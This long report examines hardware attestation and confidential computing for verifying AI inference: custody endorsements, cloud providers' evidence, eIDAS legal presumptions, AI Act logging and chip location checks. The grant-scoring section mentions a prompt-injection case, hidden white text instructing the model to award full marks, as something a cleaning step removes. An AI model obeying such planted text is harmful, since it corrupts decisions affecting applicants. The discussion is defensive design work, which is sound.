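Cankaya's 2026 draft combines several of these methods for an AI agreement between states that do not trust each other's chips. The goal is for one state to check what runs on AI servers hosted by the other, without any chip that both have to trust.

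Devices called network taps sit on the cables that connect a group of servers to the outside. They hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting state, while the host keeps the traffic itself. A glass splitter gives the host an identical copy of what the taps send, so the host can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else went out. Because the taps record everything that crosses the boundary, the host can't choose which requests enter the record.

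Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random. The host feeds the matching data into an isolated auditing room inside its data centre. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. Each set compares the data with the hashes, reruns the computation and checks whether it complied with the agreement. The room releases a result only if all the sets produce the same one, and both states see it.

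A host fails the challenge if it can't produce data that matches a hash. If the rerun gives a different output, the states investigate, because the cause could be a false claim by the host or a technical fault. They also investigate if the sets of computers disagree. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the auditing room, and Cankaya lists them as the fallback plan until they mature.

The design depends heavily on physical inspection. Cankaya assumes that monitors continuously watch the site's perimeter, the taps' cables, the radio and sound signals from the servers, and everyone who enters and the equipment they handle. Inspectors also randomly check the optical parts, the sensors and any seals, and confirm who made each device. They don't have to look inside the chips. Each state treats any chip it didn't make and assemble at home as untrusted, even after an inspection. The optical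 parts are simple enough for both sides to examine under a microscope or take to a laboratory.

Nobody has built the full system. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the servers it monitors. Cankaya leaves open how the states would securely install and power the equipment.

The hospital's regulator could use the same method without the guards. The hospital already has a copy of every scan it sent and every reading it received, which is the record the taps are meant to create. If the supplier gave the regulator version 4.2 and the details needed to reproduce its rounding, the regulator could rerun 300 of the readings a year on an ordinary server of any make.

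## Whom must a buyer trust?

Rerunning a scan in December can show that the March reading was false, but if somebody copied the scan in March, rerunning it does not remove the copy. The hospital therefore needs assurance before it sends anything.

A ledger's timestamp does little to keep data secret. Suppose the supplier anchors every quote, and researchers later publish a way to extract keys from its chips. The regulator can use the dates to decide which readings are still credible, but the hospital can use them only to identify and notify the patients whose scans it sent while the chips were vulnerable.

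Involving more companies can even make it harder to keep data secret. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that if several companies run the same model, one honest company is enough to expose a false result. But the data can leak from any company that holds it.

### The data-centre company returns

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models for TEEs, so somebody has to keep attackers away from the server, even though chip makers promoted TEEs as a way to avoid trusting the company that owns it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the makers assume the server is in a trustworthy data centre. A quote does not confirm this, because it contains the processor model, the microcode version and the software loaded at launch, but not where the processor is or who has it.

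Google publishes the firmware that starts its virtual machines, and anyone can run it on a TDX server in a basement. The quote will have the same measurements as one from Google's data centre. If a dishonest supplier did this and also extracted that server's attestation key, it could read the scans and still send the hospital valid quotes.

This is much harder in a large cloud company's guarded data centre. But a government might order the company to hand over data and forbid it to tell the customer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that such orders would have to reach both the cloud company, which controls the traffic around the TEE, and the chip maker, which probably keeps the chips' root keys. The article calls the part about the chip maker speculative.

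The cloud company also chooses which machine runs each job. *Move fast, make shit*, a blog post on the limits of confidential computing, warns that a company that has extracted one chip's secrets can send a targeted customer's work to the machine containing that chip. Proof that the machine is in the company's building would not protect the customer, because the compromised machine is in that building.

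*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on attestation at Google before moving to Apple, describing the technology's purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". Glaze adds that stealing from customers makes no business sense when one whistleblower could ruin the company. That is a reasonable basis for trusting a large cloud company, but only if that company really has possession of the machine.

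### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google sign

A custody endorsement is a signed statement of who physically controls a machine and protects it from tampering. The three big cloud companies differ in whether and how they provide one.

Amazon's signature on a Nitro Enclaves attestation also serves as the custody endorsement. However, Nitro isolates programs with Amazon's own hypervisor and does not rely on the processor to encrypt their memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* concludes that Nitro offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.

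Microsoft places a layer of its own software, called a paravisor, between the chip and the customer's virtual machine. On Intel servers, the chip's launch measurement covers the paravisor. The paravisor runs a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip, which records what the customer loaded. The virtual TPM's certificates trace back to Microsoft, which shows that the machine belongs to its Azure cloud. Microsoft has published the paravisor's source code, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running version was built from it.

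Google's TDX quotes used to lack such evidence, but Google has since added a check, which Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains step by step. Applied to the hospital's case, the checker would:

1. Verify the quote's signature, Intel's certificates and revocation lists, and the nonce.
2. Compare the firmware measurement with a value that Google has signed.
3. Take the processor's identifier from Intel's certificate and look it up in Google's public registry of host machines. The entry gives the machine's region and the time when Google last renewed its attestation certificates.
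4. Confirm that the quote contains a hash of the virtual machine's project number, zone and instance number, so that nobody can substitute a quote from another virtual machine.

The basement server fails the third step because its identifier isn't in Google's registry. The fourth step is less convenient for an outsider because Google's tool gets the project and instance numbers from a service that the virtual machine can reach. The hospital would need the supplier to provide those numbers in advance.

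Flashbots, a company that develops software for Ethereum, has added the registry lookup to its own verification library. It would prefer a method that any hosting company could adopt, but Google's method is available now.

The registry does not make Google's software easier to inspect. Google signs its firmware without publishing the source code. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google also provides no signed reference values for the hardware tables that the host gives each virtual machine, which leaves room for a flaw like the one Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system.

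| | Amazon Nitro Enclaves | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud with TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the evidence | Amazon | Intel or AMD for the chip, Microsoft for the virtual TPM | Intel for the quote, Google for the approved firmware value |
| What outsiders can inspect | The measurement of the customer's program | The paravisor's source code, without a link to the running version | The firmware file, without its source code |
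| Custody evidence | Amazon's signature | Microsoft's certificate for the virtual TPM | A public registry of Google's machines |

Whom a buyer must trust also depends on the type of server. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, June 2026) announced a preview of protected Google servers with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and AMD's SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, the hardware signs attestation reports for SEV-SNP and TDX, but for plain SEV the signature comes from a virtual TPM that Google manages. On the preview servers, NVIDIA therefore vouches for the GPU, but the hospital has only Google's assurance about the rest. A buyer should ask which kind of attestation each server provides. One customer quoted in the announcement wants hardware-signed attestation for both the CPU and the GPU.

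A cloud company can load a signing key into its SEV-SNP servers. The key's certificate names the company, which gives the hospital some evidence that the company has custody of the server. But AMD provides the same key for all the company's servers of one product line and firmware version. A thief who extracted it from one server could impersonate the others, and revoking the key would affect them all.

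### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

After the attacks of 2025, Intel advised platform owners to show which machines they control. Its proposed method is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, which Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, set out in a July draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force. It works as follows:

1. When a company installs an Intel server, the server generates a platform identity, which later appears in the evidence accompanying its quotes.
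2. The company signs a statement that this identity belongs to a named owner, preferably given as an internet domain, between two dates.
3. The hospital receives the statement along with a quote.
4. Its verifier checks both signatures and the dates, then compares the platform identity in the statement with the one in the evidence.
5. If they match, the verifier reports the owner's name. It should also report who signed the statement, and the hospital decides whether to accept them.

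Because Intel does not sign the statement, a supplier could endorse a server in its own basement under any name. To prevent this, the hospital has to obtain the cloud company's certificate by a separate route and reject statements from anyone else. The draft leaves this to the system's users.

The statement can also become outdated. Intel's tool makes it valid for five years by default, and the draft provides no way to revoke a single endorsement. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine from the data centre and still pass the check. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods and a factory reset whenever a machine changes hands. The reset gives the server a new identity that the old endorsement doesn't match.

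But a reset may not stop someone who has already stolen the attestation key. The thief could present the old certificate with the old endorsement, which would still match. To reject them, the verifier would need to know that Intel had revoked the certificate or that the company had revoked the key it used to sign the endorsement. The company can limit the disruption from revoking a key by using a separate signing certificate for each batch of machines.

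Intel's endorsement tools are recent. Benny_Intel announced the first version in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum. That version could only extract platform identities, but by the July draft, Intel's published tools could also sign and check endorsements. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel plans to include endorsements in the quote, which gives hosting companies a reason to wait. Smaller hosts such as OVH and OpenMetal would benefit most, because a TDX quote from one of their servers currently looks the same as one from a server that an attacker physically controls.

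Even a current endorsement identifies only the company the machine belongs to. The hospital still has to judge how well that company guards its buildings and whether its host software is safe.

### The Proof of Cloud registry

Some hosting companies can't or won't endorse their machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose members include several blockchain projects, is building a registry of such machines that outsiders can maintain. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes an append-only public list that maps the hardware identifiers of Intel and AMD machines to verified facilities. Several members check and sign each entry, so none can approve a machine alone. A verifier takes the identifier from a quote and looks for it on the list.

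The alliance plans three levels of assurance, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found only the first in operation. At that level, people confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. Checking every processor this way would be slow for a large cloud. The alliance's website accepted quotes for verification, but the public could not yet query the registry, so a hospital would have had to rely on the website's answer. Phala, one of the companies behind that service, also sells computing on such machines, so it has an interest in the outcome.

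The second level would use a protocol from *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk, Miller and colleagues, 2025), designed to combine the chip maker's root of trust with the data centre's. The TEE and a data centre TPM both record measurements of the same start-up process, and the verifier compares them. The TEE's quote also contains a hash of the TPM's key, which exposes attempts to combine evidence from two machines. Time limits make it harder to relay a challenge to a distant machine.

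This protocol checks the hypervisor, which Intel's endorsement does not, but it takes more work to install. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, who helped design it, say that Intel's simpler method may be enough for an ordinary cloud, where one company owns and manages the machines. Both methods depend on the data-centre company's records. The protocol's designers also assume that this company won't open its own servers, because being caught would damage its reputation.

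The planned third level would monitor machines continuously, which could reveal that someone had moved one after the inspection.

### Choosing who checks the quote

The hospital also needs a verifier. Intel (2024) compared four options: the cloud company's service, the application vendor's service, an independent service, and one that the customer builds with Intel's software. According to Intel, every option except the first separates the verifier from the company that runs the machines. But the hospital's application vendor is the supplier, so using its verifier would give the hospital a check on the cloud company but not on the supplier.

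The claim that a verification service is "independent" needs the same scrutiny, because Intel's example of such a service is its own Intel Trust Authority. Lugani and Narjala announced in June 2026 that customers of Confidential Space, a Google service for processing shared sensitive data, could use Intel's service in place of Google's verifier. If the hospital did this, the verdict wouldn't depend on Google, but the hospital would rely on Intel both to make the chip and to report honestly on it. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert, a company that issues certificates for websites, also provides third-party attestation for Google's cloud.

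MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from a US non-profit research organisation, would require suppliers to disclose such dependencies by stating whether the evidence leads directly to the chip maker's certificates or passes through a service run by either the cloud company or the chip maker. MITRE does not rank these arrangements, because a hospital that already trusts its cloud company to secure the building may reasonably trust that company's verifier as well.

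Buyers have less choice with GPU evidence. MITRE's *Annex B Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026) lists direct verification, without the GPU maker's service, as unavailable on managed clouds. Google Cloud's documentation, however, includes a tool that checks an NVIDIA GPU's report on the customer's own virtual machine.

Google also warns that a known fault can make this GPU check fail, and advises customers to stop the machine completely and start it again. A hospital that often sees such failures may be tempted to send scans anyway, so it should decide beforehand that its software will hold scans until the check passes, even if readings arrive late.

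The hospital can protect itself from a false verdict by running its own verifier, but this does not protect it from a stolen key. An outside audit has a similar limit. NCC Group's (2025) review of Confidential Space did not assess Intel TDX itself.

### When the cloud company designs the chip

Large cloud companies increasingly design their own chips. The Trusted Computing Group notes that customers gain some protection when the chip maker and the cloud company are separate, because the two would have to collude to deceive them. If they are the same company, a device certificate can confirm that a job ran on the promised machine, but it gives no outside check on that company.

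This arrangement also makes custody easier to prove. Only Amazon can issue a Nitro attestation, so the hospital needs no registry to learn whose machine signed it. An Intel quote provides a second company's signature, but the hospital needs separate evidence of who holds the machine. If the hospital mainly fears its supplier, Amazon's simpler evidence may be better. If it fears the cloud company, or a government that can give that company orders, it should prefer separate companies, ideally in different countries.

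A very large buyer can arrange more, as Apple did with its ledger of the Google machines it uses. A hospital is unlikely to get such terms and will have to choose among the standard services.

### What an audit of Venice found

Venice sells access to AI models and offers a mode that encrypts prompts end to end. In 2026, the developer of a tool that connects to this mode examined which parts of the system its attestations covered. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes the results.

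The tool encrypts a prompt on the user's computer with a public key from an Intel TDX attestation. Venice can't read the prompt as it passes through, but a gateway, which is a TEE run by Phala, decrypts it before it reaches the model. The gateway then sends the prompt over a new encrypted connection to an attested router, which forwards it to a GPU server. The user checks the gateway and relies on its software to check the next machine.

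This could still be secure if the gateway's code were fixed and refused to continue after a failed check. The developer found several weaknesses:

- The gateway used a development version of its base software and built its program at start-up, so the attestation did not identify the exact code that ran.
- Someone might have installed a key for remote login with full control of the gateway, and the attestation would not show whether they had.
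- The approved settings allowed public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose parts of failed requests.
- The gateway recorded the result of its check on the next machine but did not stop if the check failed.
- The attestations did not cover the model's weights or the software that served it.

None of these findings shows that anyone read a customer's prompts. But for the hospital, a single error message containing part of a scan or patient record could be a breach. The hospital would also have no proof that version 4.2 produced the reading. The developer still considers the service better than an unsupported promise not to keep logs.

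The developer built a tool for Venice's service and so has an interest in it. But a separate report on Venice also found that attestation covered only parts of the system. That report is part of a project by the researcher Andrew Miller, who runs a website that tests about twenty such providers every day.

### When the model's owner must trust the buyer

The hospital could avoid sending scans away by running version 4.2 on its own servers. The supplier would then have to trust the hospital not to copy the model. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is an open standard for this situation, in which the model stays encrypted until the customer's machine meets conditions set by its owner. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange:

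1. The program on the hospital's server asks a key broker, the service that controls the decryption key, for a single-use challenge.
2. The main processor, and the GPU if the supplier requires it, produce attestations that cover the challenge, the program's measurement and a temporary encryption key.
3. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's decryption key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

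OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration does not show this, because it runs the broker and the program together as ordinary software, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but not the GPU's signatures, so a supplier would still need to test the hospital's hardware.

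A stolen attestation key defeats this system too. This is a serious problem for the supplier, since a hospital with its own servers has the physical access needed to extract one. The hospital's own custody endorsement would give the supplier little reassurance. A supplier worried about copying could insist on servers in a third company's data centre, but both sides would then have to trust that company.

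The owner can withdraw access if the conditions change, but this can't erase a copy that someone has already decrypted and taken. Withdrawing access can also interrupt an honest hospital's service. Before relying on such a model for urgent scans, the hospital should find out who runs the broker, what happens if it fails, and when the supplier may refuse a key.

### What the hospital can ask for

The hospital can make each of these requests before it sends a scan:

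| Request | Whom the answer relies on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh quote covering the key that will encrypt the scans | Intel, AMD or Amazon | Someone may have stolen the signing key |
| Evidence of who holds the machine | The cloud company, or the members of a registry | The company may move the machine or attack it |
| A GPU report tied to the same session | NVIDIA, and the program that joins the two reports | The program may contain a flaw |
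| Measurements of every program that can read a scan, including any gateway | The people who reviewed those programs | Reviewers may miss a harmful setting |
| The hash of version 4.2 | The program that measured the model, and whoever approved the hash | The approved model may still make mistakes |
| A verdict from outside the supplier and cloud company | The chosen verifier | It may accept a forged quote |
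| A ledger entry for the quote | The ledger's keepers | The scan may leak anyway |

The hospital's own software should refuse to send a scan if any required check fails. If the hospital can run only a few of these checks, it should start with the fresh quote, the custody evidence and the list of programs that can read the scan. It can also remove names and other unnecessary details from each file, which limits the damage from a leak and doesn't require trusting any outside company.

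## Whom must a regulator trust?

The hospital can refuse to send a scan until every check passes, but the regulator investigates only after the scan has been read. Suppose it opens an investigation in December 2026 into a scan that the supplier read in March. By then the supplier may have replaced the server, and it knows which of its readings turned out to be wrong.

Dates therefore matter more to the regulator than to the hospital. The hospital could send a nonce in March and wait for the answer, but the regulator, checking in December, needs the date to decide whether version 4.2 had clearance that day, whether the chip's certificate was valid then, and whether anyone could already forge such a quote when the supplier anchored it.

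Missing records can mislead the regulator even more. Suppose the supplier produced 10,000 readings in a year and 200 were wrong, an error rate of 2%. If it deletes 150 of the wrong ones, only 1.5% of its records, 50 errors remain among 9,850 and the rate falls to about 0.5%. Every remaining quote is genuine, and rerunning a random sample would show only that version 4.2 produced those readings.

The hospital's own list of scans would expose the gap. But if a patient sues both the supplier and the hospital, the hospital may also want to leave scans out. The regulator can guard against this by having each side report its daily count, with one hash that covers the day's records, before either knows which readings will cause trouble. They could still agree to omit some records, but they wouldn't know which omissions would help them.

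### What EU courts presume

In the European Union, the regulator can use providers whose records courts presume to be reliable. The relevant law is eIDAS, a 2014 regulation on electronic identity and trust services, such as issuing certificates and timestamps. According to *Explaining eIDAS* (Rijo, 2026), a "qualified" provider submits to an outside audit every 24 months, receives its status from a national supervisory body, and appears on a published list.

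Under the European Union's eIDAS regulation, courts presume that a qualified timestamp gives the correct date and time, and that nobody has changed the stamped data since. Anyone who disputes the date has to produce evidence against it. A court can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it isn't qualified, but the party relying on it may have to show it is accurate.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) amended eIDAS to cover electronic ledgers. Courts now presume that the records in a qualified ledger are unaltered and in the correct chronological order. The wording of the presumption doesn't mention a record's date or time. LSTI sells audits to ledger companies, and its *Who is eIDAS Certification for Qualified Electronic Ledgers Aimed At?* goes further than the regulation by saying that the presumption covers both.

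A ledger's provider can close most of this gap with timestamps. Suppose it gets a qualified timestamp at 14:00 and enters it as record 500. At 15:00, it gets another on the ledger's latest hash, which by then covers 620 records. Record 560 must have entered the ledger between 14:00 and 15:00, because it comes after record 500 and the 15:00 hash covers it.

Another eIDAS service, qualified registered delivery, is a better fit for the hash that the supplier could send the regulator every evening. When data is sent this way, courts presume that the named sender sent it, that the named recipient received it, that it arrived unaltered, and that the dates and times are accurate. A patient who suspects the regulator of protecting the supplier would no longer have to rely on the regulator's files.

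The 2024 amendment also created qualified archives, which could store the quote along with its certificates and revocation lists. Courts presume the integrity and origin of archived data for as long as the provider preserves it. The provider must keep the data readable even after the technology behind it becomes obsolete, which would suit a hospital that keeps scans for 30 years. National supervisors check that qualified providers have plans to keep information accessible if they close.

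### Does a qualified ledger exist yet?

The technical rules for qualified ledgers are in the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2531* (2025). According to Europalov's *eIDAS-forordningen*, the Commission published them on 17 December 2025, so they took effect on 6 January 2026. A provider that follows them must:

- establish the origin of each record through a signature or seal that the user creates with a qualified certificate
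- link the records with SHA-256 or a comparable hash function
- keep its own signing keys in a certified security device
- scan its systems for weaknesses every quarter and hire or run a penetration test (a simulated attack) every year
- tell its supervisor a month before any planned change that could significantly affect the service, and within 24 hours of discovering an unplanned one

Europalov's copy of the recitals adds that a provider may show in other ways that it complies with eIDAS. The supervisor would still need to approve the method.

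Bitcoin would have great difficulty qualifying because, as LSTI explains, a legal entity has to accept liability for the ledger's governance and for security breaches, and Bitcoin has no such entity. A consortium ledger such as Hedera has a company behind it, but that company would have to become a qualified provider or work through one. It would also need signed records, because a bare hash from an unidentified customer doesn't show where it came from.

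No company appears to have announced a qualified ledger by early December 2026, and the preparations for one are recent. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2164* (2025) refers to an updated standard that lets national lists show the new services, and in March 2026 the European standards body CEN (2026) published a specification for trust services on ledgers. A regulator can easily check a supplier's claim to use a qualified ledger against the national lists, because a service is qualified only if it appears on one of them (ETSI, *Trust Service Providers*).

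For now, a supplier that wants a legal presumption should get a qualified timestamp. It can also anchor the same hash on Bitcoin or Hedera. A court may find that persuasive, but the supplier might have to pay an expert to explain why.

### The legal standing of a chip maker's quote

eIDAS gives a chip maker's quote no legal presumption of its own. The closest category is probably the electronic seal, which a company uses much as a person uses a signature. An *advanced* seal must identify its creator, and the creator must be able to keep the signing key under its control with a high level of confidence.

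The creator of an Intel quote is hard to identify. Intel certified the key but did not sign the quote. The data-centre company owns the machine but can't use the key if the TEE works. The certificate names a processor, which is not a legal person. The creator of an Amazon Nitro attestation is easier to identify, because Amazon runs the machine and the attestation's signature is checked against Amazon's own certificate.

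A qualified seal carries a legal presumption that even an advanced seal lacks. To get it, the supplier would have to seal the record itself, using a qualified certificate and a certified device. Courts would then presume that the record came from the supplier and had not changed, but not that the quote inside it was genuine. If the supplier had forged the quote with a stolen key, the record would still have a presumed origin and, with a qualified timestamp, a presumed date.

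The law also requires more protection for a ledger provider's keys than chip makers give to some attestation keys. Under the implementing regulation, the provider must protect its keys with a device certified to at least level 4 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. Until the end of 2030, the device can instead be certified to a comparable US standard. The certification must take physical security into account. By contrast, Intel's TDX attestation keys are in the server's main memory, and Intel excludes physical attacks from its guarantee.

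| Evidence | What an EU court presumes | What the regulator still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified timestamp | The date and time are accurate and the data is unaltered | Whether the record is true |
| Record in a qualified ledger | The order is correct and the data is unaltered | The date, unless a timestamp supplies it, and whether the record is true |
| Entry on Bitcoin or Hedera | Nothing | That the ledger is reliable, and whether the record is true |
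| Chip maker's quote | Nothing | That the key was safe, that the measured software was sound, and when the chip signed |

A qualified provider might narrow the gap. eIDAS provides for "electronic attestations of attributes", such as proof of a person's age or qualifications, and it defines attributes to include characteristics of objects. A qualified provider could perhaps check a server's quote and certify that the server held version 4.2. A qualified attestation has the same legal effect as a lawfully issued paper one. This is only a possible reading of the rules, and a court would still have to ask how the provider knew which version the server held.

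The Commission also plans to use eIDAS signatures when it investigates AI model providers. Rijo reports that the draft rules would require companies to sign their submissions with a qualified electronic signature, which would identify who made a statement to the regulator but wouldn't involve the hardware.

### What the AI Act requires companies to log

The EU AI Act requires companies to keep records about high-risk AI but, unlike eIDAS, doesn't give those records any special weight in court. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records should help to identify risks and to monitor the system after its release.

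The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition in public places. Logs for these systems must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. The Act has no such list for systems that analyse medical scans. A supplier of one could therefore comply without recording a hash of the model's weights, which the regulator would need to confirm that version 4.2 was running.

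Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation that uses the system to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months from 3 March ends on 3 September, so a supplier that kept the log only for the minimum period could have deleted it before a regulator arrived in December.

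These duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in fields such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The dates are fixed, so a company can't count on another delay if the technical standards are late.

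Systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate provision covers systems that public authorities use. If the supplier never makes such a change to its scan reader, the AI Act may never require it to log a reading. The regulator would have to use medical-device law, the conditions of the clearance or the hospital's contract instead.

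None of these logging duties requires a hardware attestation, a ledger or even a tamper-evident file. Hedera's argument that ordinary databases cannot credibly provide the Act's audit trails therefore concerns the quality of evidence, not the legal minimum. A regulator that wants quotes has to ask for them, and should do so when it clears the model, because nobody can create an attestation for a reading that has already happened.

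### A design for grant scoring

Bicakci's proposal for grant evaluation shows what a public body could require. The grant agency wants to keep its model and scoring rubric secret, since applicants who knew them could tailor their applications to the model. But rejected applicants and an appeals board need to know that the agency followed its own rules.

Bicakci has the agency commit to those rules in advance. When it adopts its policy, it signs a manifest with the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software, then publishes the manifest on a transparency log. It can't later switch to a rubric that favours a particular applicant and claim to have used it all along. Each evaluation then goes through these steps:

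1. The agency hashes the proposal as it arrived.
2. A cleaning program removes hidden text, such as white letters on a white page that tell the model to award full marks. It records what it removed and hashes the cleaned version.
3. A program in a TEE runs the model and hashes its output.
4. The program gets a timestamp from an outside authority, then signs a bundle with the hashes, the chip's attestation and the output.
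5. The agency puts the bundle on an append-only log.
6. A human panel reads the model's scores and makes the decision, noting where it disagrees.

An appeals board can check the attestation, compare the measurement with the manifest, and confirm that the timestamp predates the complaint. It can also match the first hash to the submitted file. Better still, applicants can hash their own copies, so the board doesn't have to rely on the agency's copies.

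The design still leaves the agency with considerable control. The cleaning program runs outside the TEE, so the chip's attestation doesn't cover it, and the board must rerun it to check that it removed only what the policy allows. The agency could also evaluate a proposal twice and log only the bundle it prefers. One remedy would be to give every proposal a public number and require exactly one bundle for each, with a logged explanation for any rerun. The log would need to record each run when it starts, or the agency could still hide the first result.

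In the fourth step, the program gets the timestamp before it signs, so the timestamp can't cover the signature. If someone later stole the signing key, the board would need the date of the log entry to show that the signature was made before the theft. Timestamping the finished bundle would be simple and would give the board a second source for that date.

Bicakci acknowledges that the agency would have a conflict of interest if it maintained the manifest, and would prefer that a regulator, a standards body or a consortium keep it. Bicakci also suggests lighter checks for small grants and chips from several makers for high-stakes decisions. The paper presents a design and reports no trial at a real agency.

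### Auditors who arrive after the event

Like the regulator, outside auditors of AI companies work from records that those companies made earlier and may have reason to alter.

An auditor could use attestations to answer some narrow questions, such as whether the model that passed a safety test is the one in service. Attestable Audits, which ties a test score to a model's hash, was built for this. Anchored hashes of each system's policy files would also help after an incident.

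Some AI companies run their own data centres. Their staff can reach the servers, so a quote is weaker evidence against deliberate deception than it would be if the company rented its servers from someone else. An auditor who suspected deception would do better to visit the site, choose which records to rerun and compare the company's logs with electricity use or network traffic measured by others.

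Auditors also need to consider who made the chips. NVIDIA sells GPUs to other AI companies and also develops its own models. Its signature on a GPU report is useful to someone auditing OpenAI, but someone auditing NVIDIA can't treat that signature as independent evidence. Google's auditors face the same problem with the chips Google designs.

Whatever the auditors choose, they should ask the companies to start sending them hashes on the first day. If they wait for an incident, they can date only what the company shows them afterwards.

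### When a government gives the orders

A regulator can order a supplier in its own country to open its records, but it has much less power over a chip maker in another country. For example, an EU supervisor can inspect a qualified timestamp provider, require it to correct a fault, withdraw its qualified status, and ask supervisors in other member states for help. It has no comparable role in how Intel manages its root keys in the United States.

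Another government may have that power. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities demand data that a company under US jurisdiction possesses or controls, even data stored abroad. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, a director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that such data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He added that this had not happened.

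If the data is in a TEE, the data-centre company may have nothing readable to hand over, and the authorities would have to break the TEE or get help from the chip maker.

Intel says it keeps copies of some of the keys it puts into its chips, and it could certify a false chip without them. A government might therefore order Intel to hand over those copies or to certify a false chip, but no such order to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA is publicly known. It is unclear whether US law would allow either order, since an order to hand over stored data is different from an order to sign a false statement.

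These orders would threaten the hospital more than the regulator, because a government that wants patients' scans has little reason to alter what a model said about them. The regulator's main problem would be a government that obtained a signing key and forbade the maker to say so. The public might then never learn that forgery had become possible, and the regulator would go on treating old quotes as safe. The regulator should worry about this mostly when the supplier is close to that government.

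### Sovereignty and foreign chips

European governments want cloud services that foreign companies and governments can't control, a goal they call digital sovereignty. Confidential computing looks attractive because a hospital could use an American cloud company without letting it read patients' scans.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, which summarises an article in The Register, reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, and some researchers question whether the technology can deliver true sovereignty. A flaw in attested TLS that can divert a connection to another machine prompted the article. Software companies can repair that flaw, but not the other problem in the report, which is that customers must trust the hardware maker.

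In the hospital's case, a European regulator would be relying on processors and GPUs that all come from American companies. Moving the servers from an American cloud company to a German one would put the building, the staff and the logs under European law, but the chips' certificates would still lead back to the United States. A European timestamp would also establish the date of the evidence under European law, but it wouldn't change who vouched for the hardware.

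The chips are still useful as evidence if the regulator suspects a local supplier of using the wrong model, because the supplier doesn't control a signature from an American company. The same signature is weaker evidence if the regulator suspects the US government or a company that cooperates with it. To rule those out, the regulator would have to rerun the reading on a computer from another country or demand a mathematical proof.

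China's government has expressed stronger doubts. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip NVIDIA had designed for sale in China. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors or remote off switches. The regulator didn't publish technical evidence of a backdoor.

China raised the concern that NVIDIA's H20 chip might have a backdoor, and NVIDIA rejected it. Whether the chip has a hidden function is conjecture. NVIDIA's closed firmware makes the question hard for outsiders to settle, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor. MIRI's design for rival states avoids this dispute because it doesn't require a chip that both sides trust.

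### Chips that report where they are

China's concern was partly a response to American proposals. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved some through other countries. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location within six months of the bill becoming law. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks.

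One method uses the time a chip takes to answer. A server sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it, and the server measures the delay *t*. Signals in optical fibre travel at a speed *v* of about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the distance *d* between them can't be more than

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

If the signed answer arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres from the server. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may have been busy. The exporter would therefore need servers near each permitted site, and would investigate chips that never gave a fast answer.

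Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built optional software along these lines, using its GPUs' confidential-computing features. This would be another form of attestation, with the chip's key used to verify where the chip is instead of what it ran. It would have the same weakness, because a smuggler who extracted the key could put a small computer near the server to sign the answers while the GPU ran in another country.

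A location check could show the hospital's regulator that a GPU was near the supplier's declared data centre on 3 March, if someone recorded the result that day. It wouldn't identify who had physical access to the GPU, or show that the GPU processed the scan. Location checks might also discourage some buyers from accepting attestation at all. A foreign hospital that wants proof of which model it is using may not want a chip that reports its position to an American company. The chip maker would need to let customers see exactly what each signed answer contains.
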